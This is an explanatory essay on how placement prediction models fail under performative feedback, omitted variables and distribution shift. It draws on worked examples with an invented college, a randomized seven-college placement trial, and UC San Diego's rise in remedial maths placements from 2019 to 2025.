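A "high" chance can become false if too many people act on it, but a prediction can also make itself come true. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Long before machine learning, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy it described, as *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts.

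Course placement can work like the bank's interest rate. Suppose the invented college changes its label to whether a student passes the standard course within two years, whichever course the student takes first. One year, a faulty estimate gives Middle scorers a 55% chance of passing, so the rule sends all 400 to the remedial course. Suppose the remedial course doesn't change what they know, but 30% of them drop out before reaching the standard course. Of the 280 who continue, 65% pass, which is 182 students, or 45.5% of the band.

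The college retrains its model, which now gives Middle scorers a 45.5% chance of passing. That is below the cut-off, so the next cohort's Middle scorers also go to the remedial course. 45.5% of them pass, and their records support the same placement. If the college had put Middle scorers in the standard course, 65% would have passed, and the rule would have kept placing them there based on those records.

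The calibration check would not detect the mistake, because the model predicts a 45.5% pass rate and 45.5% of students pass. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that when predictions shape outcomes, they can match the observed frequencies perfectly and still explain none of the variation between people.

A remedial course that works well can cause the opposite problem. Suppose 30% of the 300 Low scorers still drop out, but 90% of those who continue then pass the standard course, for an overall pass rate of 63% (189 of 300). The retrained model predicts that Low scorers are ready for the standard course, so the college places the next cohort directly in it, and only 40% pass. After the next retraining, the college places Low scorers in the remedial course again. If it always retrains on the latest cohort, the band's placement will keep switching between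 the two courses.

### What retraining settles on

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining settles down. They write D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining fits the next model to the data that the current one produced:

θ_next = the θ′ that minimises the average loss of θ′ on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss, which measures prediction error, is smooth and strongly convex (it curves enough to have a clear minimum) and if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. A fixed cut-off, such as 60%, breaks the last condition, because every student in a band changes course when the band's estimate rises from 59% to 60%.

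A stable model may not be the most accurate one. The performatively optimal model minimises the average loss of θ on D(θ), accounting for the different data that a different model would have produced. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same formulas can describe a college where a forecast of poor results slightly discourages students or their teachers.

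Suppose half the students are high scorers and half are low scorers. The model forecasts a chance of 0.5 + θ for high scorers and 0.5 − θ for low scorers. Their actual chances are 0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ, where μ is the effect of the score and ε is how strongly the forecast influences those chances. Under squared-error loss, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1.

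| Model | θ | Forecast for low scorers | Low scorers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to outcomes without forecasts | 0.200 | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| Stable | 0.222 | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 25.0% | 27.5% |

The optimal model has the lowest average error even though it underestimates low scorers' pass rate. Its lower predictions push that rate further from 50%, which makes the outcomes easier to predict. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from low scorers doing worse, so a college that cares about how many students pass should not choose a model by accuracy alone.

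The college can instead treat the placement as one of the causes of the outcome, much as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction itself. It would record where each student started and estimate two chances of passing for each band, one for each starting course. Under a fixed rule, all students in a band start in the same course, so the college can estimate only one of the two chances. Placing some students by lottery would let it estimate the other. If the college randomly chose 40 of the 400 wrongly placed Middle scorers for the standard course, about 26 of them, or 65%, would pass, compared with 45.5% of the others. The college could then see that its placements were causing some of the failures they predicted.

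## Relevant variables that the model leaves out

Suppose the invented college has results from every score band again, and its placements have no effect on who passes. Its rule can still misplace students if the records leave out a relevant variable. Of the 400 Middle scorers in the old cohort, 300 had continuous schooling, and 75% of them passed. The other 100 had missed long stretches of school, perhaps through illness or a move between countries, and only 35% of them passed. The college never asked about schooling, so its records show only that 260 of the 400 (65%) passed.

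Interrupted schooling is an omitted variable, a fact that affects the outcome but is not among the model's features. If Z stands for the omitted variable, the pass rate at a given score is an average over the values of Z:

P(Y|X) = sum over z of P(z|X) × P(Y|X,z)

Three-quarters of the Middle band had a 75% chance of passing and a quarter had a 35% chance, so the band's pass rate was 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.65.

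### When the hidden mix changes

If half of the next cohort's 400 Middle scorers have had interrupted schooling, the band's pass rate falls to 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.55, although students with the same score and schooling history are as likely to pass as before. A college that records only scores would call this concept shift, because the same score now goes with a lower pass rate. If the college also recorded schooling, it would call the change covariate shift and could use importance weighting to correct its predicted pass rate. The weights would be 200/300 = 0.67 for continuous schooling and 200/100 = 2 for interrupted schooling, giving 150 + 70 = 220 weighted passes from the old cohort out of 400, or 55%.

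When Z has two values, the change in the pass rate is the change in one group's share of students multiplied by the gap between the two groups' pass rates, here 0.25 × (0.35 − 0.75) = −0.10. An omitted variable therefore can't cause a shift if it doesn't affect the pass rate among students with the same score, or if each group's share at each score stays the same.

The usual response to concept shift is to refit the rule to new results. The table shows how this would affect the Middle band.

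| Rule | Placement of the new Middle scorers | Students with a 75% chance sent to remedial | Students with a 35% chance sent to standard | Correct forecasts out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, scores only | All standard | 0 | 200 | 220 |
| Refitted rule, scores only | All remedial | 200 | 0 | 180 |
| Scores and schooling | Split by schooling | 0 | 0 | 280 |

The refitted rule has the correct pass rate for the band, but that rate, 55%, is below the cut-off, so the rule sends everyone in the band to the remedial course. About 150 of the 200 students with continuous schooling would have passed the standard course.

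### An error that needs no shift

An omitted variable can also cause misplacements in a cohort identical to the old one. Suppose 60 of the 300 Low scorers took the maths test in a second language, and 70% of them passed the standard course. Some of their wrong answers came from misreading the questions, so their scores understate their maths ability. The other 240 Low scorers had a pass rate of 32.5%, so the rate for the whole band was 40%.

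The rule sends all 60 to the remedial course, though their chance of passing is higher than the Middle band's average. They are a fifth of the Low band, but the 120 Low scorers who could have passed include 42 of them. Neither a test on held-out students nor a comparison of predicted and actual pass rates by band would reveal the problem, since both rates are 40% in the Low band. The college would have to record the language and compare pass rates by language.

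### When the missing fact also affects the score

The Middle-band example kept 400 students in the band, but interrupted schooling would probably lower scores as well. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) analyses hidden variables that influence both the features and the outcome. When such a variable becomes more common, the mix of scores, the overall pass rate, the scores typical of those who pass and the pass rate at each score can all change together. A college that corrects for covariate shift or label shift alone would then be relying on a false assumption.

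One simulation used data from several environments, which for a college might be different years or schools. The outcome rose with the feature within every environment, but the average of the hidden variable differed between environments. A straight line fitted to the pooled data sloped downward, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the feature's average, corrected the slope. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden variable improved predictions further, and adding the hidden variable itself improved them most.

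### Evidence from census data

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) deliberately left education out of a model that predicted who had a job. They trained the model on people in West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. Using their method, they attributed much of the loss to a change in the relationship between features and outcome. After they added education and retrained the model, still on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

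Outside such staged cases, nobody knows in advance which variable is missing. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 169 pairs of populations, most of them in different places. In each pair, a model trained on one population lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy on the other. In 87% of the pairs, over half of the loss came from a change in P(Y|X). They suspect that missing features are the reason but did not test this across all the pairs.

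The researchers examined one case closely, a model trained to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000. It was right 81.7% of the time in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. To find out where the relationship between people's characteristics and their income had changed, they fitted a model in each place, focusing on the kinds of people common in both, and looked for the groups where the two models disagreed most. One such group was college-educated people working full-time hours in fields such as management, finance and law. When the researchers added a feature for English-language ability, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, and the gap between the two places shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

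Accuracy in California rose only from 81.7% to 81.8%. A developer who tested the feature only on Californians would probably have dropped it as useless. Liu and colleagues describe the exercise as an illustration, and one successful example can't show how often such a search finds the right variable.

### Testing a richer formula at seven colleges

In a trial where colleges added other variables to test scores, Bergman and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each college and subject. Test scores explained roughly 10% of the variation in who passed in maths and less than 1% in English. School grades typically explained another 10% in both subjects. Most of the variation remained unexplained even with every variable included.

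From 2016 to 2018, software randomly assigned students who had just finished their placement tests to be placed either by test scores alone or by the algorithm. Neither students nor instructors knew which system had made a placement. The researchers could calculate both placements for every student, so they knew which students the two systems would have placed in different courses.

Of the 5,224 students whom the algorithm placed in maths, 1,479 (28%) got a different placement from the one their test scores would have given them, 988 of them higher and 491 lower. (The paper gives 23% because it counts everyone assigned to the algorithm, including students who did not take the maths test.) In English, the algorithm changed 3,503 of 6,393 placements (55%), 3,136 of them upwards.

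| First-term outcome | Placed by test scores | Difference with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in college-level maths | 37.6% | +6.6 points |
| Enrolled in it | 28.0% | +2.6 points |
| Passed it | 15.5% | +1.9 points |
| Placed in college-level English | 49.2% | +32.2 points |
| Enrolled in it | 47.1% | +13.6 points |
| Passed it | 29.2% | +7.0 points |

These gains came both from the extra information the algorithm used and from the new cut-offs the colleges set. A lower cut-off on the old test would also have raised placements. The value of the extra information is clearer among students the two systems would have placed differently. Students whom the algorithm placed in the college-level course, but the test would not have, passed 60.7% of their first-term maths credits and 62.6% of their English credits. Students whom the test placed there, but the algorithm would not have, passed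 44.2% and 49.6%. Over the whole study period the differences were smaller, at 10 points in maths and 12 in English.

Students placed by the algorithm attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits, down from an average of 3.5. They earned 0.56 more college credits, up from an average of 16.8, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Students whom the system placed in both subjects earned 1.3 more credits, a clearly significant gain. After two and a half years, the earliest cohort was ahead by 1.7 credits.

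The researchers report that pass rates did not fall. Across all college credits, the rates were nearly identical, at 63% with the algorithm and 64% without. The additional English students may have been somewhat weaker, though. Enrolment in college-level English rose by 13.6 points and passes by 7.0, or about one extra pass for every two extra enrolments, compared with a 62% pass rate under the old system.

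### Who gained

Every group the researchers examined got more college-level placements, but the size of the gain varied. The Pell grants in the table are federal aid for students from lower-income families.

| Group | Change in maths placement | Change in English placement | Change in college credits earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | +10.7 points | +29.7 points | +0.1 |
| Hispanic | +3.6 points | +30.9 points | +0.8 |
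| Black | +5.4 points | +38.5 points | +0.9 |
| Men | +1.3 points | +31.8 points | −0.1 |
| Women | +14.0 points | +33.5 points | +1.2 |
| Pell recipients | +5.6 points | +28.9 points | +1.3 |
| Others | +7.8 points | +35.1 points | −0.1 |

The gain in credits was statistically significant only for women and Pell recipients. When the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons, they found that Black students gained more than white students in English placement. In maths placement, women gained more than men, and Hispanic students gained less than white students. Pell recipients also avoided more remedial credits than other students. No group had a significant change in pass rate after the adjustment.

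### Unwarranted disparity

Placement rates alone can't show whether a system treats equally prepared students alike, because groups may differ in how many of their students are ready. Bergman and colleagues therefore measured unwarranted disparity, the difference between two groups' placement rates among students with the same outcome in the college-level course. They write it as

Δ = (1 − μ) × (gap among students who would fail) + μ × (gap among students who would pass)

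Here μ is the share of all students who would pass if placed directly in the course. Suppose a system gives college-level places to 80% of the group A students who would pass and 50% of those who would fail, but to 60% and 40% of the same students in group B. If 63.5% of all students would pass, Δ is 0.365 × 0.10 + 0.635 × 0.20 = 0.16. On average, group B's students are 16 percentage points less likely to get a college-level place than group A's students with the same outcomes.

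Calculating Δ requires knowing who would have passed, including students a system rejected. The trial made this nearly possible at one college, where at least one of the two systems would have put 99% of students in college-level English and 93% in college-level maths. Random assignment let the researchers observe a random sample of each system's choices. They assumed first that all of the few students rejected by both systems would pass and then that none would, which gives the ranges in the table. A positive number indicates an advantage for the group named first.

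| Comparison | Test, maths | Algorithm, maths | Test, English | Algorithm, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 14.6 to 18.8 | 6.0 to 6.8 | 21.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| White and Hispanic | 13.8 to 15.4 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Men and women | 12.8 to 13.5 | 1.9 to 2.0 | −2.7 | −0.5 to −0.4 |

By this measure, at least 80% of the raw gap in maths placement between white and Black students and 96% of the gap between men and women were unwarranted under test-score placement. The algorithm reduced every disparity in maths, and only the one between white and Black students remained statistically significant.

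The near-zero figures for English are weaker evidence than the maths results that the added information helps. The estimate for white and Hispanic students is exactly zero, with a standard error of zero, which suggests that the algorithm put nearly all of them in the college-level course. A system that accepts everyone would show no disparity, whichever variables it used. Both sets of results come from a single college.

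### What the old records could not teach

At the same college, the researchers measured how much selective labels harmed a model's predictions. They fitted one model only to students whose test scores would have placed them in the college-level course, as a college without a trial would have to do, and another to students on both sides of the cut-off. In maths, the two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.94, and their mean squared errors were 0.23 and 0.22 respectively. In English, the correlation was only 0.22, and the errors were 0.39 and 0.23.

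Giving every student a 50% chance, which requires no model, would produce an error of 0.25. The English model built on selected students did much worse than that, and the better model did only slightly better. In English, school grades and test scores had smaller weights in the model built on selected students, possibly because students who got in despite weak results in one respect tended to be strong in another.

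A student's chance of passing one course also leaves out how the student would have done in the other. When the systems disagreed about a student, random assignment had in effect decided whether the student took the remedial or the college-level course, so the researchers could estimate which course led to more credits. They estimated that only 10% of students benefited from remedial maths and 6% from remedial English. The students who seemed to benefit from remedial maths had higher algebra scores than the rest, with an average of 60 compared with 46. If that estimate is right, placing the lowest scorers in remedial maths sends the wrong students there.

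Over the first five years, the algorithm cost colleges an average of $140 more per student than the test alone, with a range of $70 to $360. Much of this paid for typing in school transcripts by hand, and running costs were only $40. Students saved about $150 each because they attempted fewer credits. The total cost per student, including the public money that pays for most of each credit, fell by $240.

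### Noisy answers and unstable ones

The trial shows that adding variables can improve placement. It did not test whether the added variables protect a placement rule against later shifts, which depends on how accurate and stable those variables are.

Suppose the invented college starts asking students about interrupted schooling, and one answer in five is wrong. Of the 400 new Middle scorers, 200 report continuous schooling and 67% of them pass, while 200 report interruptions and 43% of them pass. If the college applies the 60% cut-off to each group separately, it sends 40 students with a 75% chance of passing to the remedial course, instead of 200. But a noisy variable removes only part of the shift. Because each answer covers a mixture of histories, the pass rates for the two groups have still fallen, from 72% and 52% in the old cohort to 67% and 43%.

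Adding an unstable variable can make predictions less accurate. Once applicants learn that interruptions count against them, they may all report continuous schooling. If the old answers were accurate, the rule would give every new Middle scorer a 75% chance of passing, although only 55% pass. A rule based on scores alone would have predicted 65%.

What a missing answer predicts can also change. School grades were missing for 37% of students in the seven-college trial, so the formulas included an indicator for missing grades. In one college's maths formula, the weights appear to treat a student without grades like one with a school average of about 86, although the average among students with known grades was 78. The formula was fitted to students who had already got into the college-level course, and those without grades may have been unusually strong in other ways. The indicator's weight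 would become wrong if the college began to collect grades from everyone who had them.

Adding variables also leaves fewer records in each group. The 35% pass rate for students with interrupted schooling is based on 100 results and has a standard error of about 4.8 points, twice that of the whole band's rate. Twelve yes-or-no questions would create 4,096 possible combinations, far more than the college's 1,000 records.

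Some researchers therefore recommend using fewer variables. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes proposals in medicine to keep only predictors that are causally related to the outcome or, in a stricter version, only those that cause it. These proposals aim to simplify the model and reduce the number of variables that differ between hospitals. The stricter version would be awkward for placement because it would have to discard test scores and school grades, which do not cause students to pass.

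The available evidence favours keeping informative variables. Reddy and colleagues cite a comparison by Nastl and Hardt on 16 datasets, where models with all the variables did better than models with only causal ones on both familiar and new populations. They suggest that the extra variables stand in for hidden ones. But good results across many datasets don't guarantee that a particular variable used by a college, such as self-reported schooling, will keep its meaning.

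### The school as a stand-in

A college that can't ask about interrupted schooling might instead use the school a student attended. Suppose 80 of the old Middle scorers came from a school with frequent closures, and 60 of them had interrupted schooling. The pass rate was 45% for those 80 students and 70% for the 320 from other schools. Adding the school as a feature would raise the number of correct forecasts in the band from 260 to 268. It would also send 20 students with continuous schooling and a 75% chance of passing to the remedial course, because most of their schoolmates had interrupted schooling.

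The stand-in can also go out of date. If the closures stop and only 20 of the next 80 students have had interruptions, 65% of the 80 will pass, but the rule will still predict 45%. In the seven-college trial, the school a student had attended added little to the predictions once the formula included grades and test scores, so those colleges had little reason to accept the risks of using it.

### The dispute over protected attributes

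Race, sex and other legally protected attributes raise the same statistical questions, along with a moral one about treating people as individuals. The argument for including them is that the same score may mean different things in different groups, and a model without group information has to apply the same relationship between score and outcome to everyone. *College-Success Algorithms Often Get It Wrong for Students of Color* (Sparks, 2024) reports on a study by Hadis Anahideh and colleagues that followed Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. In that study, low admissions-test scores predicted whether students would earn a degree less accurately for Black and Hispanic students than for white students.

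An attribute left out of a model can still influence its predictions through other features that are correlated with it. *Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (2021) notes that unprotected features can harm a model's accuracy and fairness in this way. None of the formulas in the seven-college trial contained protected attributes, yet one still left a six-point unwarranted disparity between white and Black students in maths.

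Including protected attributes may change little. Yu et al. (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, used records of 93,457 students to predict who would drop out after a year. They built models with and without gender, minority status, financial need and whether the student was the first in the family to attend college. The models performed equally well overall, and those with the attributes were only marginally fairer. The researchers concluded that including the attributes is preferable, but a marginal gain is a weak reason to do so if students or courts object.

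Background information does not make a model fair either. The models in Anahideh's study used it and still wrongly predicted failure for about 20% of Black and Hispanic students who went on to earn degrees, compared with 12% of white and 6% of Asian graduates. Common techniques for reducing bias made little difference. If the groups graduate at different rates, even well-calibrated predictions would probably produce some of this gap.

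Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect from removing race in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*. They had 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. They trained a model on three years of admissions decisions, ranked the next year's applicants and examined the top 20%. They compared the full model with one that had no racial data because the US Supreme Court had effectively banned race-conscious admissions in 2023.

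| | All features | Without race | Without any "uncontrollable" features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented minorities in the top group | 53% | 20% | 15% |
| Low-income applicants in the top group | 31% | 26% | 16% |
| Top group actually admitted or waitlisted | 47% | 49% | 46% |

The "uncontrollable" features included race, sex, family education and type of school. Removing race raised the top group's average test result from roughly 1480 to 1490 on the SAT. It also made individual rankings less consistent. When the researchers retrained the models on random resamples of the same records, the full model almost always placed 9% of applicants in the top group, while the model without race did so for only 5%.

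These results are weak evidence about whether race would help predict who passes a maths course. The label was the university's past admissions decisions, made when it could consider race, so race helped predict them partly because admissions officers had used it. Lee, Harvey and colleagues show what a ranking loses when it can no longer reproduce that policy. A placement model predicts course results, for which Yu and Lee's evidence on dropout is more relevant, though still indirect.

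A protected attribute can also be a stand-in with the same faults as the school. If interrupted schooling is more common in one ethnic group, a model that uses ethnicity will lower the predictions for members of that group whose schooling was continuous. Recording whether each student's schooling was interrupted avoids this. For the 60 Low scorers who took the test in a second language, the invented college could offer the test in their first language. It would need new results before it could use the translated test, because a given score would not mean the same thing as on the English version. The colleges in the seven-college trial preferred to place such students by a separate process.

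## Maths placement at UC San Diego, 2019 to 2026

In autumn 2020, 32 first-year students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) placed into the university's lowest maths course. In autumn 2025, 921 placed into its two lowest courses. In the meantime, a pandemic closed schools, the university changed whom it admitted, and the maths department changed its placement rules. Working out which shift caused the rise requires separating changes in the students from changes in how UCSD placed them.

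Most entrants place into a maths course through earlier coursework. The rest sit the Math Placement Exam, which is the only way into the lowest courses, according to UC San Diego's *Math Preparation Workgroup* (2025). Math 2 began in 2016 as a course in high-school maths for fewer than 100 students a year. In 2023 its instructors found that many students had gaps going back to elementary school. The department rebuilt Math 2 around material from grades 1 to 8, and in 2024 it added Math 3B for high-school material. Two precalculus courses, Math 3C and 4C, come next, followed by calculus.

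The yearly figures come from *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*, by the UCSD Department of Mathematics. LCFF+ schools are Californian public schools where more than 75% of pupils are poor enough to qualify for free or reduced-price meals, are learning English or are in foster care.

| Autumn | Entrants | Math 2 | Math 2 or 3B | Any course below calculus | From LCFF+ schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
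| 2019 | 5,997 | 48 | 48 (0.8%) | 864 (14.4%) | 1,039 (17.3%) |
| 2020 | 6,449 | 32 | 32 (0.5%) | 897 (13.9%) | 814 (12.6%) |
| 2021 | 7,516 | 191 | 191 (2.5%) | 1,517 (20.2%) | 894 (11.9%) |
| 2022 | 6,551 | 390 | 390 (6.0%) | 1,852 (28.3%) | 1,790 (27.3%) |
| 2023 | 6,992 | 490 | 490 (7.0%) | 1,891 (27.0%) | 1,850 (26.5%) |
| 2024 | 7,319 | 528 | 916 (12.5%) | 1,576 (21.5%) | 1,799 (24.6%) |
| 2025 | 7,799 | 665 | 921 (11.8%) | 1,283 (16.5%) | 1,553 (19.9%) |

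The size of the rise depends on the measure and the starting year. The 2025 figure of 921 students is 29 times the 2020 figure but 19 times the 2019 figure. The share of entrants starting at any level below calculus doubled by 2022 and has since fallen most of the way back.

The figures became national news in November 2025 with UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025). Its first version reported that one in eight entrants had maths skills below middle-school level. The corrected version reports that one in twelve were below middle-school level and roughly one in eight were below high-school level.

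### Six possible causes

The features here are the contents of an applicant's file, such as grades, courses and school, and the label is whether the student places into Math 2 or 3B.

| Possible cause | First cohort clearly affected | Shift it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling lost in the pandemic | 2021 | Label shift, if fewer students were ready |
| Admissions without SAT or ACT scores | 2021 | A changed mix on a variable missing from the file, which looks like concept shift |
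| More entrants from LCFF+ schools | 2022 | Covariate shift |
| Grade inflation | Gradual | Concept shift |
| A higher cut-off for Math 3C | 2024 | Concept shift, because the label changes |
| No calculators in the placement exam | 2024 | Concept shift, because the label changes |

Math 2 placements rose sixfold between 2020 and 2021, while the share of entrants from LCFF+ schools fell slightly, so a change in schools cannot explain the jump. The 2021 entrants were both the first to have spent a full school year in the pandemic and the first the university admitted without test scores, so these two causes cannot be separated by date.

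Other University of California (UC) campuses went through the same pandemic and had the same testing policy. When UCSD surveyed their maths departments, about half said the number of students unable to start precalculus had doubled since 2019, and the rest said it had tripled. If those figures are comparable with UCSD's, causes common to the whole system explain only a small part of UCSD's rise. The figures may not be comparable, because the campuses use different placement tests and UCSD started with very few such students.

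The UC San Diego workgroup treats the loss of the SAT as a central cause, but also notes that admissions staff never made robust use of the scores when applicants had to send them. The scores probably mattered more in placement than in admissions. A student with a good SAT score could skip the placement exam, which is the only exam that can put a student in Math 2. After 2021 fewer students had a score to show, so more had to take the exam. Some of the early rise in Math 2 placements may reflect more testing rather than weaker students, even though the department's placement rules stayed the same until 2023.

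### How much came from the mix of schools

Enrolment from LCFF+ schools doubled in 2022. UCSD received 1,251 more applications from these schools than the year before and admitted 44% of their applicants, up from 35%. The share of those admitted who enrolled rose from 23% to 30%. Dividing the workgroup's placement counts by the department's enrolment figures gives a placement rate for each type of school.

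| Autumn | LCFF+ entrants in Math 2 or 3B | Other entrants in Math 2 or 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 106 of 894 (11.9%) | 85 of 6,622 (1.3%) |
| 2022 | 265 of 1,790 (14.8%) | 125 of 4,761 (2.6%) |
| 2025 | 492 of 1,553 (31.7%) | 429 of 6,246 (6.9%) |

From 2021 to 2022, the LCFF+ share grew by 15.4 percentage points. The gap between the two groups' rates was 10.6 points in 2021 and 12.2 in 2022. The effect of the changed mix can be estimated by multiplying the growth in share by the gap, as in the interrupted-schooling example. By this estimate, the changed mix accounts for 1.6 to 1.9 points of the total 3.4-point rise, or about half.

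The workgroup gives a larger figure, that 80% of the additional Math 2 students in 2022 (159 of 199) came from LCFF+ schools. That count also reflects a higher rate of placement in Math 2 among students from those schools. At the 2021 rate, the extra enrolment would have accounted for roughly 106 of the 159.

The mix matters much less over the longer period. If the 2021 rates had held and only the mix had changed, about 264 of the 2025 entrants would have placed into Math 2 or 3B, compared with the actual 921. This is the same calculation as weighting the 2021 records by importance. The mix accounts for 9% to 21% of the rise since 2021, depending on which year's gap between the two groups is used. The LCFF+ share fell from 2022 to 2025, so all of the rise in those years came from changes within the groups.

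A rise within groups this broad isn't necessarily concept shift. When UCSD admitted a larger share of applicants from LCFF+ schools, it may have accepted lower-ranked applicants from each school. The other group includes first-years from outside California, whose number roughly halved in 2022 as the university made room for residents. If those students were strong in maths, having fewer of them would have raised that group's rate even if Californian schools were preparing their students as well as before. From 2024, the new cut-offs also affected the rates.

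### The cut-offs and the calculators

In *Gazing at vs. Bridging the Math Preparation Gap*, Just Equations, a nonprofit that campaigns on maths and equity, accuses the workgroup of leaving out two changes. UCSD had raised the threshold for precalculus and banned calculators from the placement exam. Either change would have put more students in remedial courses even if their preparation had stayed the same.

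The department's figures support the point about the threshold, at least for 2024. The number of students in Math 2 or 3B nearly doubled that year, from 490 to 916, but Math 2 grew only from 490 to 528. Almost all the growth was in the new Math 3B, and the department says that most of those students would previously have gone into Math 3C. It had raised the threshold because 34% of Math 3C students failed in autumn 2023. The new course and the higher threshold cannot explain the rise from 32 students in 2020 to 490 in 2023, because both came later.

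The department disagrees about calculators. It went from discouraging them to banning them between 2023 and 2024, but it considers the effect minor because the exam's questions are mostly conceptual. It also points out that it had not changed the cut-off for calculus. If the ban had lowered many students' marks, more of them should have missed that cut-off, but the number starting below calculus fell from 1,891 to 1,576.

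This is decent but inconclusive evidence against a large effect. A better-prepared intake could have hidden some of the damage, and a calculator ban might hurt students near the bottom of the scale more than those close to calculus. Giving the exam to comparable groups of students, one with calculators and one without, would answer the question.

The department cites failure rates to defend its recalibration. In Math 3B's first three terms, 42%, 51% and 37% of students failed. The department then moved more students down into Math 2, and in autumn 2025 the Math 3B failure rate was 15%. But removing the weakest students from a course normally lowers its failure rate, whether or not those students are better off. More than half of the students who took Math 3B in its first autumn passed. Some students like them may now start in Math 2, where the department cannot see whether they would have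 passed Math 3B.

Students who start in a lower maths course tend to have worse results later. Among the 298 students who placed into Math 2 in 2017 to 2019, 46% graduated within four years, compared with 74% of all 2019 entrants. Several members of the earlier UC San Diego workgroup warned against treating the placement as the sole cause, since it may simply identify students who need more help in general. The later workgroup's remark that few if any Math 2 students have finished an engineering degree needs similar care, because only one of the 2020 entrants who placed into Math 2 had been admitted to an engineering major.

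### School grades as weak evidence

High-school maths grades only weakly predict maths placement at UCSD, which limits their use to an admissions office that wants fewer students in Math 2. The correlation between average high-school maths grade and placement result is about 0.25, so a linear prediction from grades would explain roughly 6% of the variation in results. In 2024, over a quarter of Math 2 students had a perfect 4.0 average in maths.

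Course titles are hardly a better guide to students' maths level. Of the 2024 entrants who tested below middle-school level, 94% had gone beyond the required three years of maths. Their highest course was precalculus or calculus for 42% and statistics for 44%.

The correlation probably understates how predictive grades could be across all applicants. UCSD admits students largely on grades, and its application readers' overall scores have a correlation of about 0.8 with applicants' grade rank within their school. Most applicants with poor grades never enrol, so grades vary little among enrolled students and can't predict much within that group.

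Even so, the grades seem to have changed in meaning. Between 2020 and 2023, average maths grades rose in almost every placement category, including Math 2, which suggests grade inflation more than label shift.

UCSD tried out a maths-only grade average when it selected its 2025 entrants. Staff used it as a cut-off for applicants with lower overall scores whose first-choice major required calculus. They also raised the admission standard somewhat for applicants from LCFF+ schools. The university estimates that several hundred applicants missed out on an offer as a result.

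The number of students in Math 2 or 3B rose from 916 to 921. In *Issues of Concern to Senate Faculty and Upcoming Events* (2025), the chair of the UC San Diego Academic Senate called the results disappointing. The share of the group from LCFF+ schools fell from about 61% to 53%, but the number from other schools grew from roughly 360 to 429. A grade cut-off could not have excluded the students with perfect averages. The cut-off may have prevented a bigger increase, since the intake was larger in 2025 and the share in these courses fell from 12.5% to 11.8%, but there was no comparison group selected without it.

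### The Math Index

The workgroup's main proposal was a model called the Math Index, which estimates each applicant's chance of placing into Math 2 or 3B. UCSD cannot test applicants before admitting them, so the index predicts the exam result from the high-school transcript. The inputs are

- grades in the three required maths courses, and the average grade in any others
- the number, level and topics of the further courses
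- the last year in which the student took maths
- the overall grade average
- the high school attended.

The model is a regression on students in maths-intensive majors who entered in autumn 2023 and 2024. The workgroup planned to set aside the 2025 entrants to check it, refit the weights every year as new placements came in, and eventually predict Math 2 and Math 3B separately.

The workgroup included the applicant's school in the model because students with similar transcripts did very differently on the exam depending on which school they came from. A test of whether all schools graded to the same standard gave a figure below 0.01%, which the workgroup describes as the probability that standards are identical. Such tests normally give the probability of seeing differences this large if standards were identical, but either way the result is strong evidence that they are not. The drawback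 of including the school is that two applicants with the same grades get different predictions because of how earlier students from their schools did.

Applicants whose first-choice major needs no calculus would be exempt, and so would those who had already shown their ability through college credit or advanced exams. For the rest, the workgroup considered a strict cut-off on the index and also a running total of expected remedial students. The total adds up, over everyone admitted,

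P(enrols) × Math Index

Making an offer to an applicant with a 0.25 chance of enrolling and an index of 0.6 adds 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 to the expected number of students in Math 2 or 3B. Two thousand such offers would add 300, the most the workgroup wanted for 2026–27.

This formula doesn't require enrolling and placing low to be independent, although the workgroup says it assumes they are. They probably aren't, because the strongest applicants often choose Berkeley or Los Angeles instead. But the model learns only from students who enrolled, so the index already estimates the chance of a low placement among those who enroll. Multiplying that by the chance of enrolling gives the chance that an applicant will do both, provided that the same sorts of applicants keep turning UCSD down.

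### How the index would cope with further shifts

The index should handle another change in the mix of schools fairly well, because the school is one of its features. It is weakest for schools with few records. If a school has sent three students in two years, its estimate depends on three exam results.

A general fall in readiness would be harder to handle, because the index would keep predicting the old rate until someone corrected it. The 2026 applicants would enter two or three years after the students in its training data. Further grade inflation would have the same effect. Refitting the index every year shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

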